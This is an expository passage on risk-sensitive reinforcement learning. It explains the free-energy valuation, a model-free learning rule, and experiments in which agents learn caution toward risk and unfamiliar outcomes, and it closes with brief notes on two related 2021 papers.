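The 2016 planner lets an agent distrust its model of what its actions will lead to. A parameter β sets the agent's attitude. At 0 the agent trusts the model, with a negative β it plans for worse outcomes than the model predicts, and with a positive β it plans for better ones. In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues looked for a way to learn such an attitude from experience, without a model. They cite the planner as a demonstration of how to combine limited deliberation with model uncertainty.

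They value an uncertain outcome X at

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)]

This is the free energy difference from the basic theory, with the probabilities of outcomes in place of the prior policy. At β = 0 it becomes the plain average. The difficulty is that the logarithm stands outside the average, so a single observation gives no unbiased estimate. Delétang and colleagues propose updating an estimate v after each observation x by

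v ← v + 2η σ(β(x − v)) (x − v), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

For β = 0, σ is always one half and the rule is ordinary averaging. For a negative β, outcomes below the current estimate get more weight than outcomes above it, so the estimate settles below the mean. If the outcomes follow a normal distribution, the estimate settles exactly at the free energy, which is the mean plus β/2 times the variance. A normally distributed outcome with mean 1 and variance 1 is therefore worth 0.6 to an agent with β = −0.8. For uniformly distributed outcomes, the estimates in the tests did not match the correct values, though they still rose with β.

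Delétang and colleagues trained agents to reach a reward near water while a strong wind pushed them in a random direction half the time. Agents with a negative β took a long way round, while those with a positive β walked along the water's edge. Time spent in the water increased steadily with β. However, the most cautious agent did not always reach the goal, and the neutral one earned the most reward on average.

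In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) made agents cautious by changing their training experience rather than their learning rule. The work built on *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020), which found that agents with memory, trained on many related tasks, come to act almost as if they were reasoning ideally with probabilities. Such agents respond to risk, where the probabilities are known, only through its effect on the average outcome, and they treat ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown, as if it were ordinary risk.

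To make agents sensitive to risk, Grau-Moya and colleagues altered the training environment by multiplying the probability of each next state by the exponential of β times the value the agent gave it. With a negative β, states the agent valued less became more likely, and the agent learned to be careful. The early theory used the same exponential reweighting, and the paper cites the 2016 planner. The agent values an option at roughly its mean plus β times its variance. This adjustment is twice that of the 2021 rule because the agent no longer subtracts a KL penalty for the distorted probabilities.

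In the test, agents chose between an urn of worthless white marbles and one with a mixture of white, green (worth 1) and red (worth −1). At β = −1 they mostly chose the white urn, and they chose the mixed urn more often as β increased. Agents trained with β = 0 should have been neutral, but were only close to it.

For ambiguity, the researchers first trained 20 agents on urns with only white, green and red marbles. When these agents met an unfamiliar colour, their valuations differed, and the differences grew with the number of unfamiliar marbles. Another agent saw only the average and spread of the 20 valuations and learned to choose on that basis. Its training included blue marbles, which were new to the other 20. It was later tested on urns with yellow marbles, which none of the agents had seen, and it avoided them if blue marbles had been worth −1 but sought them out if blue marbles had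 a high value.

A similar experiment in a grid world showed the same pattern with grey marbles. The cautious agent collected fewer of them. It also collected somewhat fewer of the green marbles it knew to be good, because avoiding two colours made the green ones harder to reach.

The ambiguity method is less closely connected to the early work. It has no β and no information penalty, and detecting novelty through disagreement was already common practice. Grau-Moya and colleagues also depart from a fixed attitude, arguing that caution should depend on an agent's experience, as a cyclist may ride more carefully after an accident. This dependence is also the method's weakness, because an agent that has met only harmless surprises in training will learn to favor new ones, including dangerous ones.

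Two other 2021 papers that Grau-Moya co-wrote probably come from a different line of work. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* describes experiments for finding out why an agent acts as it does, since watching it is often not enough. *Shaking the Foundations* deals with sequence models, the type of system behind chatbots, which can mistake their own actions for evidence. For example, a model that imitates an expert doctor may choose a treatment at random and then infer that the patient has the matching disease, because the doctor would have known the disease before choosing. The remedy is to treat the model's actions as interventions, so that it learns from their consequences but not from the choice itself. Ortega and Braun had proposed this treatment of actions in 2010, separately from their theory of bounded rationality. The shared idea and Ortega's part in both 2021 papers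 make a connection likely, but it does not involve the information penalty.
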